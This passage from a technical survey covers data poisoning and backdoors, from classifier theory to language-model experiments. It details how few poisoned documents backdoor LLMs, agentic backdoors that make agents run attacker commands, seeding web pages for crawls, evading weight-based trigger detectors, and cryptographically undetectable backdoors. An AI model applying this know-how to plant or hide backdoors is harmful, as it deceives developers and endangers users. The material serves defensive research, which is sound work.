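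Unlike with ERM, collecting more clean data helps. To withstand 5,000 injected emails, even a unanimous vote needs just over 10,000 parts. A provider with 100,000 clean emails would have about ten in each part, too few to train most filters, but a provider with ten million would have about 1,000.

A learner could use such a vote in Theorem 18, since the proof depends only on the error rates of the two models. But the theorem allows a fixed share of the set to be injected, and voting works poorly in that case. If 10% of examples are injected and spread at random, any part with seven or more examples is more likely than not to contain an injected one.

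### How much poisoning any learner can tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this limit comes mostly from the learning problem, not the voting. For a given input, let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to label it reliably. They conjecture that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n changes. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples can reduce any learner to guessing.

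Intuitively, if one in n examples is poisoned, a random sample of n will contain about one poisoned example, so a learner that needs n examples can't count on getting a clean sample. In Kearns and Li's problem, refund offers make up 1% of clean mail, so a learner needs about 100 emails to see one. With N = 10,100 training emails and n = 100, N/n is 101, and the attacker made the true label undecidable by injecting 100.

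Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture in several special cases. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/k defeats any learner. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner has to memorise each one. They also prove it for some problems with Gaussian data. The general case remains unproven, and the conjecture leaves out constant factors.

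If it holds, making the learner more data-efficient also strengthens the defence. When the training set is split into about N/n parts, most models have enough data to be right, and their vote tolerates a number of changes within a constant factor of the best possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi changed only the data augmentation (the altered copies of images used in training), which doubled the number of changes the defence was certified to tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, without lowering accuracy.

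The conjecture does not conflict with Theorem 18, which allows a sixth of the training set to be injected however hard the problem is, because Manoj and Blum assume a weaker attacker. Each example their attacker injects is a random input with a permitted trigger, and the learner knows the permitted triggers. The attacker in the conjecture can concentrate every change on a single input.

### Certifying single predictions

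A learner can also decide separately for each input whether its answer can be trusted. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, design a learner that returns a label and a number η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true classifier is in the hypothesis class and the attacker corrupted at most a share η of the training set. If the learner can't guarantee anything, it abstains.

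To label a new email, the learner finds the lowest training error among models that label it "spam" and the lowest among models that label it "not spam". Suppose the best model in the first group makes 2 mistakes on 1,000 training emails, but every model in the second group makes at least 50. If the attacker corrupted at most 49 emails, the true classifier makes at most 49 mistakes, so it must be in the first group. The learner returns "spam" with η = 4.9%, meaning the label is guaranteed to be correct if at most 4.9% of the training emails were corrupted.

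The learner can do both searches with ERM. It adds the new email to the training set 1,001 times with one label, so that misclassifying it raises the training error more than any other mistake would, and runs ERM. It then repeats this with the other label. ERM is useful here only because the learner compares the two runs instead of looking at a single minimum.

The two-feature example shows what the guarantee means for a backdoor. With only clean training data, models can give the triggered email (−1, 1) either label without making a training mistake, so the learner abstains. With the 50 injected emails, models can still label it "not spam" without a mistake, but labelling it "spam" means getting 50 of the 1,050 training emails wrong. The learner therefore returns the attacker's label, "not spam", with a guarantee that holds if at most 49 emails are corrupted. The attacker used 50, so the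 guarantee is still true, but it helps only a user who requires protection against at least 50 corrupted emails. That user would treat the answer as an abstention and might pass the email to a person.

More generally, if the class has enough memorization capacity for a backdoor, no learner of this kind can certify the correct label for triggered inputs, however much clean data it has.

Balcan and colleagues prove that their learner is optimal. If a rival model labels an input differently from the true classifier but disagrees with it on at most a fraction 2η of the training inputs, the attacker can give half of the training inputs on which they disagree the rival's labels. Either model could then be the true one, with at most a fraction η of the training set corrupted, so no learner can safely commit to a label for that input.

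How often the learner abstains on ordinary inputs depends on the problem. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, with 1% of a large training set poisoned, the learner abstains on at most about π√d · 2.1% of inputs. With nine features, this bound is about 20%. With 784, the size of an MNIST image, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on how often the learner abstains.

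This guarantee is stronger than the one from voting, which ensures only that answers are stable. A model that labels every email "not spam" is perfectly stable but often wrong. However, the learner has to assume that the problem is realizable and run ERM twice for every new input.

For a class that can fit any labels, the guarantee is empty, because models with zero training error disagree about every new input. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, add an assumption that the true classifier is simple. Suppose the true classifier switches once between "spam" and "not spam" as a single feature increases, and the attacker injects one spam email labelled "not spam" well inside the spam region. A model that fits this email needs three switches, while a model with one switch can fit every other email. A user who allows for one injected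 email and believes that the true classifier has fewer than three switches can trust the label "spam" there. Blum and Saless also give faster algorithms for some classes that avoid retraining for each input.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Sometimes the defender has no training set to filter, only a finished model from an outside company. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector. The seller could build in a backdoor and charge tax evaders to learn which small change gets a return approved. Their defence doesn't check the model for a backdoor. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

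The simplest version is for models that predict a number, where the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a prediction for an input x\*, the defender never uses the model's answer at x\*:

1. Choose two random inputs on a straight line with x\*, in such a way that each of them, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its predictions at these two points.
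3. Extend the line through the two predictions to x\*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

The attacker may control the model's answer at x\*, but a model that is accurate on average must answer most ordinary inputs correctly. If it is badly wrong on 5% of them, at most 10% of the pairs contain a bad answer. With 21 pairs, the median can be badly wrong only if at least 11 are bad, and the probability of that is below two in a million. Averaging the model's answers on slightly altered copies of x\* would not work, because the attacker can corrupt the answers on all the inputs near x\* with no noticeable loss of average accuracy.

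The basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with the number of features n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, the method loses precision because, in many dimensions, the random points tend to lie far from x\*, and small errors grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee a prediction within δ of the right value, the model and the true linear function must both match most labels to within δ/(20n). With 57 features, that tolerance is more than a thousand times smaller than δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use some trusted labelled data to reduce this loss of precision and remove any systematic bias the attacker introduced.

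Goldwasser and colleagues can produce a whole clean model when the inputs consist of yes-or-no features and the true labels depend on a limited set of strong patterns, as they do for shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find those patterns, then estimates their weights from trusted data. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, this takes far less time than any known method of learning from random examples alone.

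The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a trusted sample, but has to assume that the true labels have this simple form. The method for linear functions also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such defence works for every distribution. For example, the line method can't handle a trigger in a direction that clean inputs don't use. If all clean inputs lie in a subspace and x\* lies outside it, any line through x\* meets the subspace at most once, so it can't contain two clean inputs.

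Other defences check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check for decision trees whose inputs are made of random yes-or-no values. It rejects any input that ends up too deep in the tree, which ordinary inputs rarely do. In a tree with 1,000 end points, at most about one ordinary input in a thousand reaches a depth of 20. The check uses no training examples and is much faster than learning the tree.

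Learning safely without first finding the injected examples is consistent with Manoj and Blum's equivalence, because a safe predictor can then be used to find them. Suppose a defender trains a model on half of a poisoned set and then applies the line method to it. If the method's conditions hold, the resulting predictions are close to the truth, even on triggered inputs within the range of the clean data. The defender could compare these predictions with the recorded labels in the other half to find any that the attacker had changed by more than the method's margin of error, but does not need to do this to be safe.

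## Poisoned language models and how well a trigger can be hidden

A language model predicts how a text continues, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, many of them from public web pages that anyone can write. The training is close to ERM because it adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the text. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

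As with the training error of a spam filter, injected text counts towards a language model's average training loss only in proportion to its share α, here measured in tokens. Suppose an attacker gets 250 documents, totalling 420,000 tokens, into a training set of 260 billion tokens, and the documents are gibberish drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A model that hasn't memorised them can't get its average loss on them below ln 200,000, or about 12.2. For comparison, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3. Yet the injected documents add only about 0.00002 to the average loss over the whole training set.

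The loss on clean text should barely change either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on clean data, injecting a small share α of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to α. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, the loss on clean text rises only in proportion to α².

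The training runs by Halder and colleagues did not follow this rule exactly. The damage grew as a non-integer power of α, and the exponent changed with model size and training length. The runs measured general damage from larger amounts of corrupted text, not backdoors, and the researchers warn that the fitted law may not extend to very small shares.

### What carries over from classification

If a string never occurs in clean text, injected documents can determine how the model continues after it, and the loss on held-out clean text won't reveal this. The string plays the same role as the invisible character in the spam filter.

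The arguments about zero training error do not carry over to language models. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so, as with noisy labels, developers don't know how much loss to expect. They also stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, so a language model trained once on an injected document may not have learned anything lasting from it.

The sample sizes from the linear proof are also too large to be useful here, because they grow with the VC dimension, which is enormous for a model with billions of weights. It isn't clear what should replace the true label either, because many continuations of a sentence are acceptable. A defender who wants to minimise a robust loss would therefore first have to decide which changes to a text should not affect its continuation. For these reasons, researchers have to find out by experiment how many documents an attacker needs.

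### A near-constant number of documents

The largest such experiment comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, working with university researchers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (weight), a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

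| Parameters | Training tokens | Injected share with 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every setting three times, for 72 models in all. To test for the backdoor, they compared the *perplexity* of the text each model produced with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

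With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of the share. The model stayed in English without the trigger and after strings that resembled it.

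The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned model did about as well as one fine-tuned without poison.

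#### How far this agrees with the theory

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of injected examples that guarantees a backdoor doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern for a model of fixed size. But the theorem's number grows with the VC dimension, so it gives no reason to expect 250 documents to be enough for both a small model and one with over 20 times as many parameters. The two results are consistent because the theorem's number is sufficient but not necessary. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the larger amount of clean text.

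Timing also matters, although it isn't part of the definition of ERM. When Souly and colleagues packed many injected examples into the same training step, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it depends on the number of successive updates that include poison. When they continued training on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened. This is consistent with ERM, because the injected examples are then no longer part of the data being fitted, and fitting clean text doesn't require the model to keep or lose its response to the trigger.

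### Follow-ups in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) tested whether a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. It used 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor that affects how the model uses software tools. The runs included 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common above about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share.

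So the count mattered here too, but the threshold was several times higher than 250. The clean examples kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, a defender can easily catch the model without knowing the trigger.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

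Without the added images, the network can predict the label 7 from the shape of the digit, because every 0 to 4 in its training data carries that label. With the clean images included, shape no longer predicts the label, but the patch still does. Clarke and colleagues make the same argument with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The two-feature spam filter behaves similarly. When it is trained on the 50 injected emails alone, its shortest suitable weight vector is (−½, ½), so the weights on the wording and the invisible character are equal in size. Including the clean emails changes the vector to (1, 2), which quadruples the weight on the character.

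The effect also appeared in language models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 examples that paired a user's name with archaic bird names, plus 20,000 examples that paired other user names with modern bird names. The model answered 77.3% of general questions from the first user in a 19th-century manner, compared with at most 10% without the clean examples. When only 100 archaic examples were used and the total amount of data stayed the same, the rate was 7.7%. An attacker therefore still needs a minimum number of examples, but a defender who tests suspicious examples by training on them alone could conclude that they are harmless.

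In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found an attack whose success varied with the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Its mean success rate was 0.56 when the defender removed only a random tenth of the data and 0.48 when the defender used the strongest language-model filter.

#### Backdoors that survive later training

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from web text would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

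Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted an attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. When the trigger was something that can occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of requests, and the smaller agents on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was an unusual string planted in the material the agent reads, the largest agent produced it on only 10.5%. These rates are higher than the chance of success on a single attempt, because one success in 32 was enough to count.

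Ordinary evaluation did not reveal the poisoning. Before the clean stages, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts.

With only 2,500 injected documents, or 0.0005% of the training set, the planted string still worked on 1.4% of requests in a single run. This is a much weaker effect than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which used 250 documents. The experiments differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap, but the number of documents needed is evidently not always 250.

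Getting even 250 documents into a training set takes some effort, because developers filter web text heavily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text added to a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to add text to about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automation.

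### A trigger rule that poisoning can teach, a defender can learn

A backdoor that doesn't show up in the loss may still be detectable from other evidence. An attacker would ideally want a system of triggers in which they can produce new valid ones at will, but a defender who has seen thousands of old ones still can't recognise the next. Kaneko proves that an attacker can't install such a system by poisoning labels.

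Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker has a sample S of inputs drawn from some distribution, each labelled with V(x), and uses a training procedure Train to turn S into a backdoored model. Train may depend on V only through S. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the model M gives the attacker's chosen response to x, and 0 otherwise. The backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of non-trigger inputs from the same distribution.

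Kaneko's lemma states that

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then a learned copy of V, with error at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. To apply h to a new input, one trains a model on S, gives it the input and checks whether the backdoor fires.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. If training and checking are both efficient, so is h. Only S depends on V, so anyone with a labelled sample can run the procedure without knowing the rule. The copy misses a trigger exactly when the backdoor fails, and raises a false alarm exactly when the backdoor fires by mistake. Its total error is therefore

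ε₁ × P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ × P(V(x) = 0),

a weighted average of the two rates, which can't exceed the larger one.

This is why a defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker can recover the rule. The lemma also limits the attacker. Suppose a spammer wants the filter to pass only emails with a code computed from their text and a secret key. If no efficient method can learn to check such codes from examples, poisoned labels can't teach the filter to check them, because a successful training run would be such a method.

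#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested both cases on language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. About half of all lists are triggers under either rule.

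The attacker fine-tuned a model to give a fixed response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, on equally many labelled lists, to answer whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in the sample, their accuracy on new lists was as follows, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Model | Easy rule: backdoor | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: backdoor | Hard rule: defender |
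| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules depend on a secret, but secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. For the hard rule, the backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, because they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. In terms of Manoj and Blum's proof, the models fitted much of the injected data, but the second step failed because their accuracy on these examples did not carry over to new ones.

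In another experiment, a text triggered the backdoor if it contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko increased the sample size from 30 to 10,000, roughly tripling it at each step. For every k, the attacker and the defender reached 95% accuracy at the same step or one step apart. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. The backdoors were 79% to 90% accurate and the defender's copies were 80% to 88% accurate.

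#### Where the labelled triggers come from

The lemma is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. A mail provider with only clean mail has no triggers to learn from, and examining the filter's weights doesn't necessarily reveal any.

Kaneko tested one way to obtain labels. The search method Piccolo looked for strings that made the backdoored model give the attacker's response, and the defender then labelled new inputs from the model's responses to them. These labels worked as well as true ones when the trigger had one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as much data, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the response to look for, which a real defender might not know.

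The lemma does not cover attacks in which information about the rule reaches the model by other routes, such as inputs optimised to suit a secret key.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who has the original version of a fine-tuned model may not need any examples of the trigger to find it. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tuning run changes the response to some tokens, so the method compares the scores with those from about five clean runs and picks the token whose score is most unusual.

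On two kinds of language model, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is much more than one could learn from the training loss. However, the models had well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial.

Khilar also built attacks against the method. In one, the attacker added the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty. The method then found the trigger in none of eight models, although every backdoor still worked every time. Another attacker left the early layers untouched during training and then filled them with noise, with the same result. But both attackers controlled the training process. A data poisoner, who can only slip examples into someone else's training set, can't add a penalty to the loss or choose which layers change, so these attacks don't show that a poisoner could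 evade the method.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

An attacker who trains the model or supplies it ready-made has more options. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first applies to any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature and, if it does, gives the output the attacker chose. A defender who can only query the model has no efficient way to tell it from the original, because finding an input on which they differ would require forging a signature.

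The second result covers defenders who can also see the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models built on *random features*, which the learner draws before training and then combines using learned weights. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random draw. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting backdoored model from one trained without tampering. The training set contains no injected examples, so searching it for corruption would find nothing.

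*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. The attacker changes some weights directly and hides the change under random noise. The proof compares the result with a clean reference, the original classifier with only the noise added. If the original separates the classes clearly enough, the reference gives the same answers as the original.

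Telling the backdoored model from the reference is at least as hard as a statistical problem called *sparse PCA detection*. The problem is to decide whether random points in d dimensions vary equally in all directions or vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only k of the d coordinates. Trying every set of k coordinates would mean checking more than 10⁵⁷ sets when d = 1,000 and k = 30. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves the problem when k is at most about √d and the extra variation is small enough.

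The guarantee therefore depends on an unproven assumption, as most of cryptography does. It also depends on what the defender can compare the classifier with. The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues is about telling harmless noise from noise that conceals a backdoor. A defender with a copy of the original classifier could see at once that someone had altered the weights and refuse to use them.

Khilar cites a result by Bogdanov and colleagues showing that, for one class of deep networks, a backdoor can be hidden so that even a defender with unlimited computing time can't detect it from the weights.

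These constructions do not contradict Kaneko's lemma, because the secret enters through the weights or the random draw and the model never has to learn it from labelled examples.

#### When learning is enough for defence

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies an attacker who may choose the backdoored function directly. The attacker starts with a clean function from a known class and replaces it with another from the same class that gives a different output on a trigger but matches the original on all but a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is a random input, so the attacker can't rely on a specially chosen weak spot.

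If the class is learnable, the defender can label random inputs with the suspect function, train a new model on them and compare the two on the input being checked. The attacker's change affects so few ordinary inputs that the random sample will probably miss it. The new model is then likely to give the clean answer on the trigger, because the trigger was drawn like any other input.

With unlimited computing power, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning. In Khilar's summary, the defender's best possible confidence is

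max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and ½ is a guess. For a class with VC dimension 58, a backdoor that changes one ordinary answer in a million gives the defender near-certainty, apart from that constant. If the backdoor changes one answer in 50, the formula may guarantee nothing better than a guess.

With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, as the depth check for decision trees shows. But for very rich classes, such as all programs up to a certain size, defence becomes impossible under cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can use *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its code no longer reveals how. Kaneko points out that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot choose the function in this way.

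The trigger in this game is random, but Manoj and Blum's attacker can choose one, such as an invisible character that never appears in clean mail. A fresh model trained on ordinary inputs learns nothing about that character. The positive results for learnable classes therefore don't cover the spam filter's backdoor, even though the filter is a simple, learnable linear rule.
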